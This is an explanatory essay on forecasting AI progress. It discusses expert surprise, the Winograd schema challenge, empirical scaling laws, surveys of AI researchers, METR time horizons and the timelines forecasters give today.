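Yudkowsky's historical examples concern people at the front of their fields. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. In Yudkowsky's account, not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two, and people outside the leading project are in an even worse position to predict the date, because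 it depends on knowledge that only the project's members have.

Difficulty is also a poor guide because tools improve. Yudkowsky estimated that one student in 2017 could do in a week whatever the whole research community could do with neural networks about five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier don't notice this in their own work because they move on to harder problems.

These cases don't show how often experts are surprised. Yudkowsky picked two famous surprises, and he admitted that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. Replying in the comments below the essay, Constantin accepted that a secret project might be further along than outsiders knew, but she thought the lack of published evidence for advanced AI was still weak evidence that it was not close. She did not dispute his main conclusion, that no event would make everyone agree that advanced AI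 was close.

Another reader pointed out that forecasters can be surprised without having made a mistake. If someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 appears. Breakthroughs may arrive in the same way, so a forecaster who says "twenty years" every year until one comes could have been reasoning correctly, though nobody could have used the forecasts to tell when it was near.

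Yudkowsky argued that confident forecasts beyond a year or two had no good model behind them, which applies to optimists as well. He did not claim that general AI was near. As evidence, he described a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that it was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, one naming a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any and the other a high score on Winograd schemas.

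### How the Winograd forecast turned out

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing one or two words changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The sack of potatoes had been placed above the bag of flour, so it had to be moved first," the word "it" refers to the sack of potatoes. Changing "above" to "below" makes "it" refer to the bag of flour. People hardly notice the ambiguity because they know how stacking works.

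In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such sentences as a test. Each question uses one sentence of a pair, chosen at random. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the thing mentioned last", gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right exactly half the time. The designers also excluded pairs that a program could solve from words that often occur together. They would reject, for example, a sentence about a fast racing car and a slow school bus.

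At the time of the panel, the best scores were between 50 and 60 percent. The second panelist felt "quite confident" that nobody would reach 80 or 90 percent in two years, whatever techniques they used. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the later history:

| Date | Best result listed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 58 percent, in the only contest, on 60 questions of a related kind |
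| May 2019 | 72.5 percent on 273 of the original sentences |
| June 2019 | 89.0 percent on a related set |
| November 2019 | 90.1 percent on the same 273 sentences |

Progress in between was slight. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on the full set of 285 sentences came in 2018, at 57.1 percent. Yudkowsky mentioned a 2017 system that reached up to 70 percent, but it doesn't appear in Kocijan and colleagues' timeline. It may have been tested on an easier selection of questions.

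Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the forecast had a year left to run, so it expired around the autumn of 2018, and the panelist was right. A forecast of three years or a little more would have been wrong, because by then a pretrained language model, further trained on similar questions, had passed 90 percent. The case still illustrates Yudkowsky's point well, because the panelist could see that no existing method was about to succeed but could not foresee the method that succeeded soon afterwards.

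The Winograd schemas also directly test whether a judgement about understanding predicts performance. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and several of the people who created or promoted the challenge, deny that the successful systems have common sense. They cite experiments by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, in which existing models' scores dropped significantly after the researchers corrected for lax scoring, leftover cues in the questions, and answers that had leaked into the training data. A model may also have learned that small things fit into large ones but be able to use this only to resolve pronouns.

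Some people had foreseen this outcome. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

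Hofstadter doubted machine understanding as much as any critic of 2017, but he still expected machines to succeed at the task. The creators of the test went wrong in a separate assumption, that a computer would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people do. Kocijan and colleagues now describe this as a general error. Anyone who predicts that machines will fail at a task because they lack understanding has to make the same assumption about that task.

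### Learning curves

In December 2017, researchers at Baidu published measurements that people could use to forecast without any such assumption. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly a network's error falls as its training set grows. They noted that better network designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany". Developers can plan increases in data and computation, and the researchers wanted to know how much improvement to expect from them.

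They took the best designs for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each, they trained networks on a small random sample of the data, then on samples roughly twice as large each time, up to hundreds or thousands of times the first one. At each step they searched for the size of network that did best on a fixed set of held-out examples. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors. In every field, the best results over a wide range followed a curve called a power law:

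$$\varepsilon(m) = a\,m^{b}$$

Here *ε* is the error, *m* is the number of training examples, *a* is a constant and *b* is a negative number that determines how steeply the error falls. To halve the error, one has to multiply the data by a factor *k* for which *kᵇ* is one half, so

$$k = 2^{-1/b}$$

If *b* is −0.1, *k* is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If *b* is −0.35, the steep end of the range Hestness and colleagues report for real applications, *k* is about 7. The table applies the formula to some of their exponents. For the two language tasks, "error" means the average prediction loss per word or character.

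| Task | *b* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.0656 | 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.0936 | 1,600 times as much |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Recognizing speech | −0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Classifying photographs | −0.309 | 9 times as much |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, meaning that four times or twice as much data, respectively, would halve the error. Nobody could explain why the measured exponents were so much closer to zero.

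Power laws also clarify Chollet's remark about diminishing returns. With an exponent of −0.309, an error of 16 percent falls to 8 percent with nine times the data, and to 4 percent when the data is multiplied by nine again. Each step takes more data and removes fewer percentage points, so returns diminish from the very start of the curve. But the error keeps falling by the same proportion as long as developers can keep multiplying the data, and the curve has no point where a stall begins.

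The power law has limits. With very little data, fewer than about 25 pictures per class on ImageNet, the networks could only guess. A network of fixed size also runs out of capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. Some error must always remain, because a few labels are wrong and nobody can predict every word of a text. For next-word prediction, this remaining error might be more than half the present loss, in which case no amount of data could halve the loss.

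Better designs moved the curve down without making it steeper. Two different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent for predicting words. A better training procedure, Adam, lowered the error in predicting characters by about 5 percent at every dataset size. According to the formula, using about 1.7 times as much data would lower the error by the same amount. If such results held generally, developers could often get the same improvement by collecting more text instead of waiting for a better idea.

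The exponent for words still looked discouraging, and Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve much. Their largest sample was about 400 million words, so 39,000 times as much would be about 16 trillion. Seven years later, in 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Forecasters can use such a curve without deciding whether networks understand anything. They measure the error at several sizes, fit the curve and extend it, and the procedure is the same whether the network has learned rules of grammar or a vast number of surface cues. This is useful for forecasting, but it also means the curve can't settle the dispute about what networks learn. Hestness and colleagues drew their samples at random from one collection and tested on held-out examples of the same kind, so their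 results also don't show how networks perform under distribution shift.

The curve also does not show what a network with a given error will be able to do. The error is an average over all predictions, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose that keeping track of who knows a secret in a story reduces the error by 3 bits on one word in 10,000. The average error then falls by only 0.0003 bits, too little to notice on a graph.

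Abilities can also appear suddenly while the error falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the task in about 0.5 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will complete the task in about 60 percent of attempts. Something similar may have happened with the Winograd schemas, where scores rose from near chance to near human level in a short time.

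The evidence for the power law was weaker in 2017 than the paper's title suggests. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, noted that most studies of deep networks included no statistical tests or comparisons with other curves, and considered the power law only a good candidate. It added that later studies had found power laws over many orders of magnitude of data, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

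### The survey of researchers

Hestness and colleagues did not use their curves to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers for dates directly in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Respondents didn't need a theory of understanding to answer, though they may have relied on one.

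The researchers mainly asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three estimates, such as the probability that this would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10 percent chance within 9 years and 50 percent within 45, or by about 2061.

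Some respondents instead estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so this date shouldn't be later than the one for tasks. But on average, these respondents put the 50 percent point 122 years away, about 77 years after the date for tasks.

Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people were producing estimates they had no means of making. A reader of his essay suggested a milder explanation, and another confirmed the facts behind it. Respondents who were asked about jobs had first given dates for four specific occupations, and then for one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. After giving a late date for that job, they had to give a later one for all occupations. The reader who suggested this explanation agreed that respondents could not have thought about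 the question for long.

The wording of the question also affected forecasts in other ways. Some respondents received a year and gave a probability, while others received a probability and gave a year. In the statistical analysis by Grace and colleagues, the second group expected machines to match people about 29 percent sooner. Where respondents had studied made a larger difference. Those with first degrees from Asian universities gave a 50 percent chance of this happening within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North American universities gave the same chance within 74 years. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a person's answer.

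### Milestones that came early and late

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower achievements, most of them specific enough to check. They showed each one to at least 24 people. Each forecast date in the table is 2016 plus the median number of years.

| Achievement | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, outside the tournament |
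| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | Late |
| Write simple algorithms such as quicksort in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | Open, as far as is known |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
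| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Close, and possibly reached in 2026 |

The forecasts for poker, programming and essays were fairly good. There is little doubt that GPT-4 can write essays, since OpenAI reported that it got the highest grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays.

The forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates in which most entrants score only a few points out of 120. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student. The model could do far more computation than a student has time for, but its result came 25 years earlier than forecast.

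The research forecast is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that results without computer-checkable proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had little time to decide how many of the manuscripts would interest a top journal. The survey's milestone also required the system to come up with the theorems itself. Even so, a median forecast of 2059 would be hard to defend today.

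Progress on physical tasks was slower than respondents expected. Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations for years, but Brooks reports very slow progress with jointed robot hands, and the median forecast date for laundry folding passed four years ago. The Go milestone shows that systems also still need far more practice than people. Grace and colleagues mention that Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played millions against itself. The respondents expected too little progress in mathematics and too much in handling clothes, and no single belief about whether networks understand would have corrected both errors.

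### How later surveys moved

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a follow-up survey from late 2019, which included some of the people who had answered in 2016. The researchers surveyed gave a 50 percent chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every or almost every task that people can do. That date was almost the same as in the 2016 survey, which used a slightly stricter definition. However, they expected several near-term milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016.

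The large change in forecasts came after the release of ChatGPT. A 2022 survey by Grace and others again gave 2060 as the date for machines that could do every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their report on a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, put that date at 2047. The date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116, so asking about occupations instead of tasks still produced a date nearly 70 years later.

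The median stayed at about 2060 for six years and then dropped by 13 years in a single year. One would expect this pattern from Yudkowsky's essay, and also if researchers adjust their distant forecasts mainly when they see something surprising. In either case, the forecast made in 2016 was weak evidence about the years just after it.

### How fast AI has improved since

A stall should show up as a flattening in measures of what AI systems can do. METR, an organization that tests advanced models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same ones. A curve fitted to the results relates a model's chance of success to the time *t* that a task takes a person:

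$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

The number *k* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the value of *t* at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 16 hours or more. That is at least 274 times as long, which means the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months or less.

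METR warns that its present tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so the figure for Mythos is a lower limit. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and the figure for GPT-4 predates that correction. METR also cautions that a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a person for two working days. Such a model fails half of the tasks of that length, and most work has less clear instructions and no automatic check of the result. METR has published no horizons for some of the strongest models released since the summer.

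Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one index so that models that took different tests can be compared. Its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress continued at about the faster rate.

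The slowdown that many people feared in 2017 has not happened. But extending the earlier trend would have missed the faster growth after April 2024, which began around the time developers learned to train models to reason at length. This suggests that new training methods contributed along with more data and computation, though the timing alone can't prove it. Hestness and colleagues' curves don't predict such a change, because they describe what happens when the method stays the same.

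### Who still expects a long wait

Forecasters still disagree by decades. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events.

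Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80 percent. The answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance (half of 80) by 2050, and the median without the condition would be later. The definition is also demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute itself has warned, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

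In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed much earlier dates: August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. Part of the gap comes from its different definitions. Companies have set even earlier targets. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2016 respondents had expected that job to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

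Some prominent researchers still base their arguments on what AI systems lack. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In September, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. Brooks says that AI and robotics are at the peak of the craziest hype cycle he has seen in fifty years. He still predicts that before 2050 no robot will understand its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old understands people.

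Brooks has also made new predictions for the ten years to 2036, which will be easier to score. He expects the dexterity of deployed humanoid robots to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands. He also expects developers to constrain language models with many mechanisms, most of them not yet invented, and to compete mainly on those mechanisms. Both predictions could come true even if language models keep improving.

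The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown much sooner, for reasons that have little to do with understanding. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+".
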